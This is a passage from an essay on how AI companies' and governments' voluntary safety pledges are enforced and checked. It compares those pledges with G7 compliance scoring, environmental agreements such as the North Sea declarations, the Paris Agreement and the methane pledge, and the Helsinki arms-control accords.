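Securities law will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning may be sincere, but it is also a legal defence, since investors who have read it will find it hard to claim they were misled about the danger.

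No court or regulator appears to have punished an AI company for breaking any of these pledges. American regulators' AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do. A typical example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer".

Customers have more direct power if they buy enough. A government can write the terms of a pledge into a procurement contract and enforce them like any other term. It can also use its buying power to press a company to act against its public promises. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop doing business with Anthropic because the company would not lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

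Investors may not hold companies to their pledges either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors who buy at that price need the company to grow very fast. Meta's outside shareholders could not enforce a pledge, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

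Staff have had more success in influencing companies. In May 2024, after journalists revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, the company dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. Employees have influence because they know whether a promised test took place and rivals are eager to hire them. They don't always use it to push for caution. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had dismissed for not being consistently candid with it. The whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris would help people who have evidence of a broken pledge but don't want to resign over it.

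The penalty most often mentioned for breaking a pledge is damage to the company's reputation. Public anger worries a company most when it might lead to a law, so this penalty is hard to separate from the fear of regulation. Trump weakened that fear on the day of the accord by promising that he would "never stifle" the technology. A signatory that neglected its audits could still expect bad publicity, but it had less reason to fear that a law would follow.

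## Follow-up: deadlines, reports and outside checking

Staff, regulators and journalists can press a government or company about a broken promise only if they can find out that it broke it. That is easiest when the promise has six parts:

1. a named actor, so that nobody can assume it was somebody else's job
2. a described act, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it happened
3. a date
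4. published evidence
5. someone charged with reading the evidence
6. a consequence if the evidence is bad or never appears

British companies' duty to file accounts has all six. A private company must send its accounts to a public registrar within nine months of its year-end. The registrar publishes them, an auditor has usually examined those of larger companies, and a company that files late pays an automatic fine. International AI texts seldom come close to having all six.

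### Two promises compared

The table applies the six parts to one sentence from the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, and one from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Part | New Delhi: governments "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity | Seoul: companies will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" |
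|---|---|---|
| Named actor | "We", meaning all the endorsers together | 16 companies, listed by name |
| Described act | Missing | Publishing a document |
| Date | Missing | The next summit, in France |
| Published evidence | Missing | The framework itself |
| Someone charged with reading it | Missing | Missing |
| Consequence | Missing | Missing |

The main problem with the New Delhi sentence is that the act it describes, fostering shared understanding, is too vague. A seminar or a speech would count. Adding a deadline would not help much, because nobody could say what was overdue.

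The Seoul sentence is much better because, when the Paris summit opened in February 2025, anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published something. But nobody had the job of deciding whether the published document was a safety framework. The commitments describe in some detail what a framework should contain, so an official reviewer could have compared each document with that description. Without a reviewer, a company could publish two pages of principles and say that it had met the deadline.

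Publishing a framework was also the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. The promise to stop developing a model whose risks are too high has no deadline, and outsiders may never learn that a model has crossed a company's threshold.

### A deadline at somebody else's summit

Britain and South Korea set a deadline that fell at a summit run by France. No secretariat existed to carry the work over, so France was free to examine the frameworks, ignore them or start on something else. The UK government kept the list of signatories on its website and added the late signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit.

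Hosts have little reason to follow up on promises made at earlier summits. They get credit for new texts, and a public account of who broke the old promises would embarrass their guests. When Switzerland hosts in 2027, it will inherit documents from four summits, and no rule requires it to act on them.

The UN's Global Dialogue has more continuity. Its co-chairs also change, but UN staff remain, and the General Assembly has already mandated a second session in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue has a three-year remit, according to Tanner and colleagues, and plans a brief on how effective different governance instruments are. That could make it the closest thing to an official reviewer of AI promises, although it avoids recommending policies. The Dialogue has not yet produced any commitments to follow up.

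### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has gone further than the summits by asking an existing organisation to collect evidence. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 kinds of action for AI developers to take. G7 members then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find ways of monitoring the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

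*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's first version, in which organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered finding risks, managing them, publishing information about models, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Organisations could answer at any length and could describe one model or the whole company. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which has a simpler format, separates the questions for model developers from those for businesses that use the models, and covers AI agents.

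The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, the latest dated 19 November. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Google apparently did too. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI appear to have reported in neither. Many of the other organisations are far from being frontier AI developers. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea that has reported twice. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had none the year before. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so its officials had probably been recruiting participants.

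At that launch, the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new report. By 19 November, only about 20 had a report on the list, and Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that did not. The pledge had no firm deadline, though the OECD encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. Some may be waiting for the next batch, since the OECD published 31 of the year's 35 reports on a single day in October. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again.

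The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participating organisations to report at least every 12 months. The secretariat checks that each organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for inaccurate answers or for conduct that contradicts its answers, but the rules assign nobody to look for such cases. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large companies disclose AI risks, calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

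Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were too general to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Some large model developers had the staff to answer fully but relied heavily on links to their own published policies and were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

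The exercise seems to have been more useful inside companies. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which draws on the first 20 reports, several participants found that reporting clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking. They objected strongly to any ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admitted a safeguard had failed might rank below one that kept quiet. But customers cannot reward the more careful company if they cannot tell which one it is. Bogen and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined and what the auditor found.

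Open questions also let a company choose which risks to discuss. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed. The researchers recommend asking every company about a standard set of risks and the risks that matter most in its line of business, including what it is doing about each.

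Reporting can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report the figures annually. However, the law required those reports, and tonnes of carbon dioxide are much easier to compare than descriptions of a safety team.

### Outsiders who check anyway

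When a text appoints nobody to read the evidence, volunteers sometimes do it. In February 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its *Building Momentum* says that people must be able to state what was agreed at each summit and where implementation stands. The promise specifies who will do what, but it gives no date for the first results and does not say how the organisation will judge progress. Some of its corporate partners made promises that it would track, which may help it get information but gives it a conflict of interest. Other groups focus on companies' safety frameworks.

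The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has much more experience. Its volunteers have published a report every year since 1996 on whether G7 members kept their summit promises. The most recent, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), runs to 671 pages and covers the summit Canada hosted in June 2025.

The analysts chose 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. For each one, they searched public sources for what the seven countries and the EU had done since the summit, then gave each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. They converted the average score into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. On helping small businesses to adopt AI, for example, six members scored +1 and Japan and the United States scored 0, for an average of 0.75, or 88%.

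Compliance across all 20 commitments averaged 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026) gives a long-run average of 78%, or 71% if every year counts equally. The second figure is lower because the group scored few commitments from the early summits, and most of those scored badly. The other AI commitment from 2025, on using AI in energy systems and supply chains, also scored 88%.

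These percentages make compliance look better than it was, because a member that only partly keeps every commitment still gets 50%. Of the 160 individual scores for 2025, 106 were for full compliance, so the 80% falls to 66% if partial compliance earns no credit. The group also scored only two of the AI commitments. Scott's *G7 France* counts 70 commitments on digital technology in 2025, about two-thirds of them on AI, so the group scored fewer than one in twenty of those on AI. Neither of the two concerns the dangers of frontier models.

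A more serious problem is that the scale takes no account of how much a promise demands.

| What G7 leaders promised in 2025 | Compliance |
|---|---|
| To take actions that support biodiversity and restore nature | 100% |
| To promote investment in quantum science and technology | 100% |
| To sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| To adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |
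| To develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria | 31% |

Almost any wealthy government does something for biodiversity each year. It can also "sustain" investment in AI programmes just by continuing to fund the ones it already has. The roadmap, however, was a specific new document, and no member got full marks for it.

### AI at Evian

Scorers had less to assess after the Evian summit of June 2026. Kirton counts 172 commitments, which is above average, but none on AI in general, even though the leaders had met the heads of the main AI companies days after the United States put export controls on Anthropic's leading models. Ten commitments were on the online safety of minors, and some of those touch on AI. The leaders did not reaffirm any of the previous year's 70 digital commitments. Only eight of the 172 new commitments have a precise deadline.

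The G7 leaders' statement on minors asks ministers to assess, by the end of 2026, progress on a set of principles for protecting minors online that the ministers adopted in May. But it does not ask them to publish the assessment, and they will be judging work based on their own principles. The passage on chatbots is weaker. It says it is "important" for providers to add default safety settings, parental controls and age checks "in a timely manner", without setting a date or naming anyone to check whether they do.

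Even deciding what counts as a commitment can be difficult. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, written for the same research group, Bitter (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders wrote, in a passage about minors' safety, that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from such sharing. A scorer who relied on Bitter's account would therefore be checking compliance with a commitment the leaders did not quite make.

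### Whether high compliance is good news

Political scientists and lawyers argued in the 1990s about what high compliance with treaties means, and the same question arises with the G7's scores. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states keep most of their promises most of the time. They reasoned that governments negotiate terms they find acceptable, that reconsidering every decision takes time and effort, and that governments feel some obligation to obey the law. They attributed most failures to ambiguous text, a lack of money or staff, or changes that took longer than expected. They therefore favored clarifying the rules, making everyone's conduct visible and helping states that struggle to comply, with little role for punishment.

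George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was mostly because agreements required so little. In a deep agreement, one that makes states change what they do, a state can gain more by cheating while the others comply, so deterring cheating takes a heavier punishment.

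Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government caught breaking a promise suffers 3 units of embarrassment. If it has promised to hold an annual workshop on AI safety, it would gain only 1 unit by cancelling, so it holds the workshop. If it has promised to delay its companies' new models until outsiders have tested them, it might gain 10 units by quietly letting the companies go ahead, and embarrassment will not stop it. Governments that can foresee this will mostly promise workshops, and compliance will be excellent without any need for punishment.

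The G7's scores fit this account fairly well, since the vaguest promises got full marks and the most specific one scored lowest. A shortage of money or skilled officials can hardly explain why some of the world's richest governments did not produce a roadmap, though the Chayeses could reasonably answer that eleven months is a short time to agree on one. A single low score is also weak evidence for the account.

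The Hiroshima reports partly support both sides. Small firms often lacked the staff or information to answer, and many organisations were unsure whether to write about one model or the whole company. The OECD responded to these failures of capacity and clarity much as the Chayeses would have advised, with simpler forms and questions suited to each role. The Chayeses' account does not explain why large developers, which had plenty of staff, gave vague answers. Those companies had reasons to withhold details and risked very little by doing so.

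Both sides were writing about treaties. The Chayeses' argument is probably weaker for summit declarations, because officials who feel bound by law may not feel bound by a text that expressly creates no legal duty. If Downs and his colleagues are right, better reporting alone will do little to make anyone keep a difficult promise, such as one to halt work on a dangerous model.

A compliance score measures whether governments kept their promises, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether the summit influenced what they did. Scoring the same governments on the same promises for the year before the summit would help. If a government would already have earned +1 for its small-business AI programmes in 2024, its +1 in 2025 is no evidence that the summit changed anything. Climate diplomacy, in which governments set their own targets and review progress together, has a much longer record on which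 to try such comparisons.

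## Environmental precedents

Governments have made non-binding promises about pollution since the 1980s, and scientists can usually measure whether the pollution then fell. Environmental agreements are therefore better evidence of whether such promises work than anything in AI so far, though pollution can also fall for unrelated reasons.

### The North Sea declarations

Two treaties already covered pollution of the North Sea when ministers first held a conference about it in 1984. The Oslo Convention of 1972 dealt with dumping by ships, and the Paris Convention of 1974 with pollution from land. Each had a commission that could adopt binding rules, but the members normally acted by consensus. They included countries such as Spain and Portugal that have no coast on the North Sea. According to *North Sea Conferences*, a short history by OSPAR, the commission that later replaced both bodies,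 some governments wanted separate conferences partly because they were dissatisfied with the existing organisations' slow progress. Eight coastal states took part, along with Switzerland, where the Rhine rises.

In the North Sea Conference's *Bremen Declaration* (1984), ministers mostly left action to the treaty bodies and the European Economic Community. They supported further binding rules on dangerous substances, which those bodies were to adopt by 1985 if possible. In London three years later, the ministers set their own targets. They promised to cut the toxic substances that rivers carry into the sea by about 50% between 1985 and 1995, and to make the same cut in nutrients (nitrogen and phosphorus, which feed algae) in areas where these do harm. They also gave ships until the end of 1994 to stop burning waste at sea.

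Each government reported on its progress, and the ministers considered the reports at their next conference, in The Hague in 1990. Two years was too short to show much progress. But the ministers made the targets easier to check by listing 36 toxic substances to which the 50% cut applied. They also raised the cut to 70% for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins, and brought the end of burning at sea forward to 1991.

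Ships stopped burning waste in the North Sea in 1991. Most countries also met the target for phosphorus by 1995, but most missed it for nitrogen. Much of the phosphorus came from detergents and sewage works, which governments could regulate or pay to improve, while most of the nitrogen came from farms. The ministers who had signed ran environment departments and had little power over farming. The North Sea Conference's *Esbjerg Declaration* (1995) recalls that agriculture ministers joined a special meeting in 1993 to discuss what had gone wrong. The Conference's *Gothenburg Declaration* (2006) reported signs that less pollution was entering the sea, but no fall yet in the concentration of nutrients in the water.

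Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared the North Sea conferences with the treaty commissions, and made similar comparisons for air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They found that governments agree on ambitious targets more easily in non-binding texts. The organisers' freedom to choose who took part and which subjects to cover contributed more to this than governments' ability to avoid ratification or ignore the cost of complying. The North Sea declarations then put pressure on reluctant governments in the treaty commissions, which turned several of the targets into binding rules. Voluntary rules on trade in hazardous chemicals also later became a treaty. The researchers still thought that governments carry out binding rules more reliably, partly because they prepare them more thoroughly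 and check them more intrusively, but saw no reason why a non-binding process could not have equally intrusive checks.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement the declarations caused. In 1991 the European Community passed laws on sewage treatment and on nitrates from farms, which would have cut nutrients anyway, although the declarations may have helped to get those laws passed. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* found that such overlap can mislead researchers. It compared the effects of an EU directive on air pollution with those of the UN's Sofia Protocol, a treaty with weak enforcement. The protocol appeared to reduce emissions, but the reduction came from the EU directive.

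The International North Sea Conferences became less useful after 1990. In *Are the International North Sea Conferences making progress?*, Hagebro (2006) sorted the words that introduce decisions in five of the declarations by how firm they were. Words such as "reduce" and "prohibit", which should lead to verifiable actions, made up 19% of the total at The Hague in 1990, 2% at Esbjerg in 1995 and 4% at Bergen in 2002. Meanwhile, the total number of words introducing decisions, firm and soft, rose from 57 to 226. Hagebro admitted that the sorting is subjective. He counted "agree" as neutral, for instance. London scored only 10%, although it produced the most important targets of the series.

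His explanation for the decline is still plausible. The remaining measures were expensive or unpopular, and public interest in the environment had cooled. At Esbjerg the ministers discussed ending all inputs of hazardous substances within 25 years. A British minister later told Parliament that the United Kingdom shared this ideal but did not consider it currently practicable (Hansard (1995)).

### From Copenhagen to Paris

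Climate negotiators moved from binding targets to voluntary ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted legally binding emissions limits for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its limit. At Copenhagen in December 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, and put it to a conference of more than 190 governments. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected, so the conference could not adopt it by consensus and only "took note" of it.

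Governments used the Accord despite its weak status. It set a collective goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited each country to submit its own target for 2020 by the end of January 2010. More than 140 countries eventually associated themselves with it, including China and the United States, neither of which had a binding limit under Kyoto. But the targets fell far short of what the 2°C goal required, and the Accord had no procedure for asking countries to improve them.

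The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the voluntary targets and added binding procedures. It is a treaty, and each party "shall" prepare a national target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. Independent experts review the reports, and other governments can then question the country about them. Every five years the parties also assess their collective progress. However, no party is legally required to meet its target, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties. The negotiators chose this form partly to accommodate the United States. On the last evening of the talks, American officials noticed that the final draft used "shall" for rich countries' economy-wide targets. The word might have obliged President Obama to seek the Senate's consent, so the organisers changed it to "should".

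The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the targets with emissions every year. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the October 2026 report, the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That was slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small to show that emissions have stopped rising. The table gives the cuts that governments have promised and those that UNEP considers necessary, from the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

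| Cut in global emissions, relative to 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments fully carry out their new targets | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to limit the overshoot and return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

If countries fully met their targets, the world would warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted new targets, so many governments have neglected even this binding obligation of the treaty.

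The case for the Paris Agreement rests mainly on longer-term trends. Dawn noted that the world was on course for around 4°C of warming when governments signed it. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels would have displaced some coal without any treaty. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that the improvement has stopped. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly above its estimate for 2021 to 2024.

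National targets are also a poor guide to effort. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, wrote that many countries need stronger policies to meet their targets, and that those on track have typically chosen targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. Downs and his colleagues warned about this kind of easy compliance.

The Paris Agreement's binding form did not keep the United States in it either. The country left in January 2026, after only the required year's notice. UNEP still counted American emissions. The American government asked UNEP to remove data about the United States from its 2025 report after the comment period had closed. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, called this "obviously impossible", according to an article that e-mc2.gr republished as *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

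Climate negotiators still need consensus to agree on anything new. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement because governments could not reach consensus on the main text (The Brussels Times' *COP31 collapse* (2026)). National targets and reporting duties remain in force because neither needs a new decision each year.

### The Global Methane Pledge

Some countries at Antalya had wanted the text to cover methane, the second-largest contributor to global warming after carbon dioxide. Anderson (2026) reported in *France Seeks Near-Zero Methane Target For Oil And Gas In COP31 Deal* that France was gathering support for near-zero targets for methane from oil and gas. Governments already had a voluntary methane target in the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the European Union launched in November 2021. The pledge is a coalition statement whose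 members promise to work together to cut global methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030.

The Global Methane Pledge has 159 countries and the European Commission as members, according to *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026) from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. But China, India and Russia, which are among the largest emitters, have not joined, and the members produce only about half of human-caused methane emissions. If everyone else's emissions stayed level, the members would have to cut their own by about 60% to reduce the world total by 30%.

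The pledge also does not assign each member a share of the cut, so a government can point to the collective target while doing little itself, without missing any target of its own. Ministers meet to review progress, and many members have published national plans, but the plans do not have to add up to 30%.

Researchers at IIASA and UNEP found that the plans fall short of the 30% target for 2030. Even if governments carried them out in full, they would cut global emissions by 11% at best. A 22% cut would be possible at fairly low cost, but reaching 30% would take nearly everything existing technology can do. Emissions have risen since 2020, and in 2025 they were almost the same as in 2024.

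This is a poor result for a promise with a numerical target, a deadline and 159 signatories, especially as some of the measures are cheap. About 70% of the technically possible cuts are in fossil fuels, where companies can repair leaks and stop releasing or burning off unwanted gas. The pledge may have encouraged some governments to write plans they would not otherwise have written, so an 11% cut might still be partly due to it. The EU has gone further and passed a law on methane from energy, including imported fuel. In November 2026, however, its institutions provisionally agreed to postpone the rules on imports, so even a binding law has not guaranteed timely cuts.

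Outside measurement of methane has improved faster than government policy. Satellites can now detect large leaks from individual oil and gas sites, and UNEP alerts the government or company responsible. In 2025, UNEP reported that only about 12% of its alerts received a reply. EcoPortal's *Ember pide a la COP31 reducir la brecha de medición de metano* (2026) reports that Ember, an energy think tank, wanted COP31 to use satellites to close the remaining gaps in measurement and hold the main emitting countries responsible.

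### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, so the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested its central procedure in an experiment. For *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, they recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game for real money in groups of five.

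Each player received five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. The black chips represented cheap ways to cut emissions and the red chips expensive ones. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including the contributor. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this loss by two percentage points, so contributing 100 chips eliminated the risk. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid catastrophe with cheap measures alone.

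Suppose a group has already contributed 60 chips and one player is considering contributing another red one. The chip would pay each player 5 cents and reduce each player's expected loss by 40 cents (2% of €20), a benefit of 45 cents each. It would cost the contributor €1, leaving that player 55 cents worse off, but the five players together would gain €2.25. Each player would finish with €24, including a starting fund of €19, if all five contributed everything, and with €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

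The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then announced how many chips they intended to contribute, and contributed in two rounds. The targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see each player's figures after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and saw the average grades. The grades did not affect anyone's winnings. The averages below are from Barrett's slides, *Design of a Climate Agreement* (Barrett, 2015).

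| When players graded one another | Target | Pledged | Contributed | Range of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 35–78 |
| After pledging, before contributing | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 54–85 |
| Between the two rounds of contributions | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 30–92 |
| After all contributions | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 25–95 |

*Average chips per group, out of 100*

Review raised pledges by 9 to 17 chips but contributions by only 5 to 11, so the gap between them widened. The increases in pledges were statistically significant or nearly so, but the increases in contributions were not. Review affected contributions indirectly. Players who expected grades proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and players who pledged more, or expected more from others, tended to contribute somewhat more.

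The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of review. Contributions were 19% higher with grading at the end than with none, which reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. A real improvement of that size would be valuable, though the danger would still be very high.

When players graded one another between rounds, the grades depended only on what each player had already contributed, not on the size of the pledge. At the end, players who had pledged more received worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount, because they had fallen further short. Players also graded themselves more generously than others graded them. On average, they gave themselves a 2.4 at the end and received a 3.6 (lower is better).

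Results varied much more between groups than between versions of the game. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and six contributed 50 or fewer and so lost their €20 for certain. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first round. The successful groups averaged 0.09 free riders, and the six failed groups averaged 1.66. Part of that difference arises because a free rider's low contribution directly reduces the group's total. But other players also reduced their contributions in the second round after seeing someone hold back.

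The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were students playing for a few euros, whereas governments answer to voters and industries and will deal with one another for decades. Barrett and Dannenberg thought that real negotiations might go worse, because the players had perfect information about contributions and countries do not. They wanted governments to supplement pledge and review with agreements on particular gases or industries, under which countries gain by joining and lose by staying out. They didn't recommend abandoning pledge and review, which had done no harm in the game.

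### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI has few large actors, as the North Sea did. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and the United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power. The North Sea governments reached stronger targets once they could negotiate without the distant members of the treaty commissions. A small group of AI developers could similarly agree on tests that 88 endorsers of a summit declaration never would. But the methane pledge shows that a long list of signatories achieves little when some of the largest emitters are missing. In the laboratory groups of five, one or two free riders usually ruined the outcome. An AI agreement without Google or the leading Chinese developers would have the same weakness.

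Dated targets should also work in AI diplomacy, provided that each signatory has its own. Britain could miss its 50% cut in nitrogen, but no single country can miss the methane pledge's 30% cut because that target is collective. Dated targets also require a later meeting at which the same people examine the results. The North Sea ministers held one, with national reports, and used it to tighten their targets. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks came with no such review.

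Some AI promises, such as publishing a safety framework or sharing usage statistics, cost a developer little, like the black chips. Delaying a profitable model for months is expensive. The laboratory results suggest that asking companies to review one another's plans would produce more ambitious frameworks and perhaps a little more restraint.

Measurements of AI are much harder to reproduce than measurements of emissions. Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, and outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, which is why UNEP could refuse to leave the United States out. AI has no such unit. A test shows what a model did on certain tasks with certain tools, and a more skilful tester may get the same model to do more. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and may not know that it exists.

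Outsiders can see some of what goes into AI, such as large data centres, their electricity supply and sales of advanced chips. This helps them identify who could train a very capable model, but not what the computers are doing. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, whereas chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a given amount of fuel releases when burned.

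Partial success also helps less against some AI dangers than it does against climate change. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. If four developers withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and a fifth publishes one, the four have gained some time but may not have prevented the harm. The climate timetable would also be far too slow for AI, because parties to the Paris Agreement revise their targets every five years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

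AI negotiators can get closer to the North Sea model by choosing promises that outsiders can observe being kept. For example, a company could promise to give a named evaluator access to each new model 30 days before release, and the evaluator would know at once if the company broke that promise. Outsiders have no instrument comparable to the pollution gauge in the Rhine for checking a promise to keep risks below an acceptable level.

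## Arms-control precedents

Governments keep much of their weapons activity secret, and a government that holds back may give its rival an advantage. These difficulties make non-binding arms promises a closer precedent for AI pledges than promises about river pollution are. Some arms promises still had large effects, and one of those with the largest effects had no inspectors.

### Helsinki

The leaders of 35 states, covering the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet government mainly wanted the others to accept Europe's post-war borders. Western governments wanted promises on human rights and on letting people and newspapers cross those borders. Each side got much of what it wanted by making concessions on the other's demands.

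Western governments did not want the 1975 Helsinki Final Act to be a treaty, because a treaty might have looked like a final peace settlement for divided Germany or like legal acceptance of the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. The drafters therefore stated that the text was "not eligible for registration" with the UN as a treaty. But they required every participating government to publish it, and the governments agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how well they were carrying it out.

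Soviet newspapers printed the Helsinki Final Act in full, including its promise to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of broken promises and sent it to the governments that had signed. Activists formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77.

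A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still free to work, and they disbanded it. The Belgrade meeting had produced almost nothing on human rights, since its closing document needed Soviet consent. But the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, had raised the cases of individual prisoners there, and Western diplomats continued to do so at the next two meetings, in Madrid and Vienna.

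In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that this pressure helped to end communist rule. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions surely mattered too, and nobody can confidently separate the effects of the three. Activists found the text useful because it contained specific promises signed by their own government, and because they knew when foreign diplomats would next discuss those promises. The British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments used much the same method, at far less personal risk.

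The Final Act's military clauses succeeded less visibly. Governments promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, but nobody could check that they complied. In Stockholm in 1986 the same 35 states agreed on stricter terms, again without creating legal duties. They would give 42 days' notice of most exercises by 13,000 troops or more, and would have no right to refuse inspections. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following August. A non-binding text can evidently provide for intrusive verification, although these governments agreed to it only after eleven years and a change of Soviet leader.

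### The nuclear initiatives of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in America's tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads, and remove about 500 other tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked Soviet leaders to do the same, but he did not delay the American cuts to wait for an answer.

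Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges. The Soviet Union broke up in December, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the pledges for Russia and put figures on some of them. Russia would destroy a third of its tactical naval warheads, half of its warheads for air-defence missiles and half of those for tactical aircraft.

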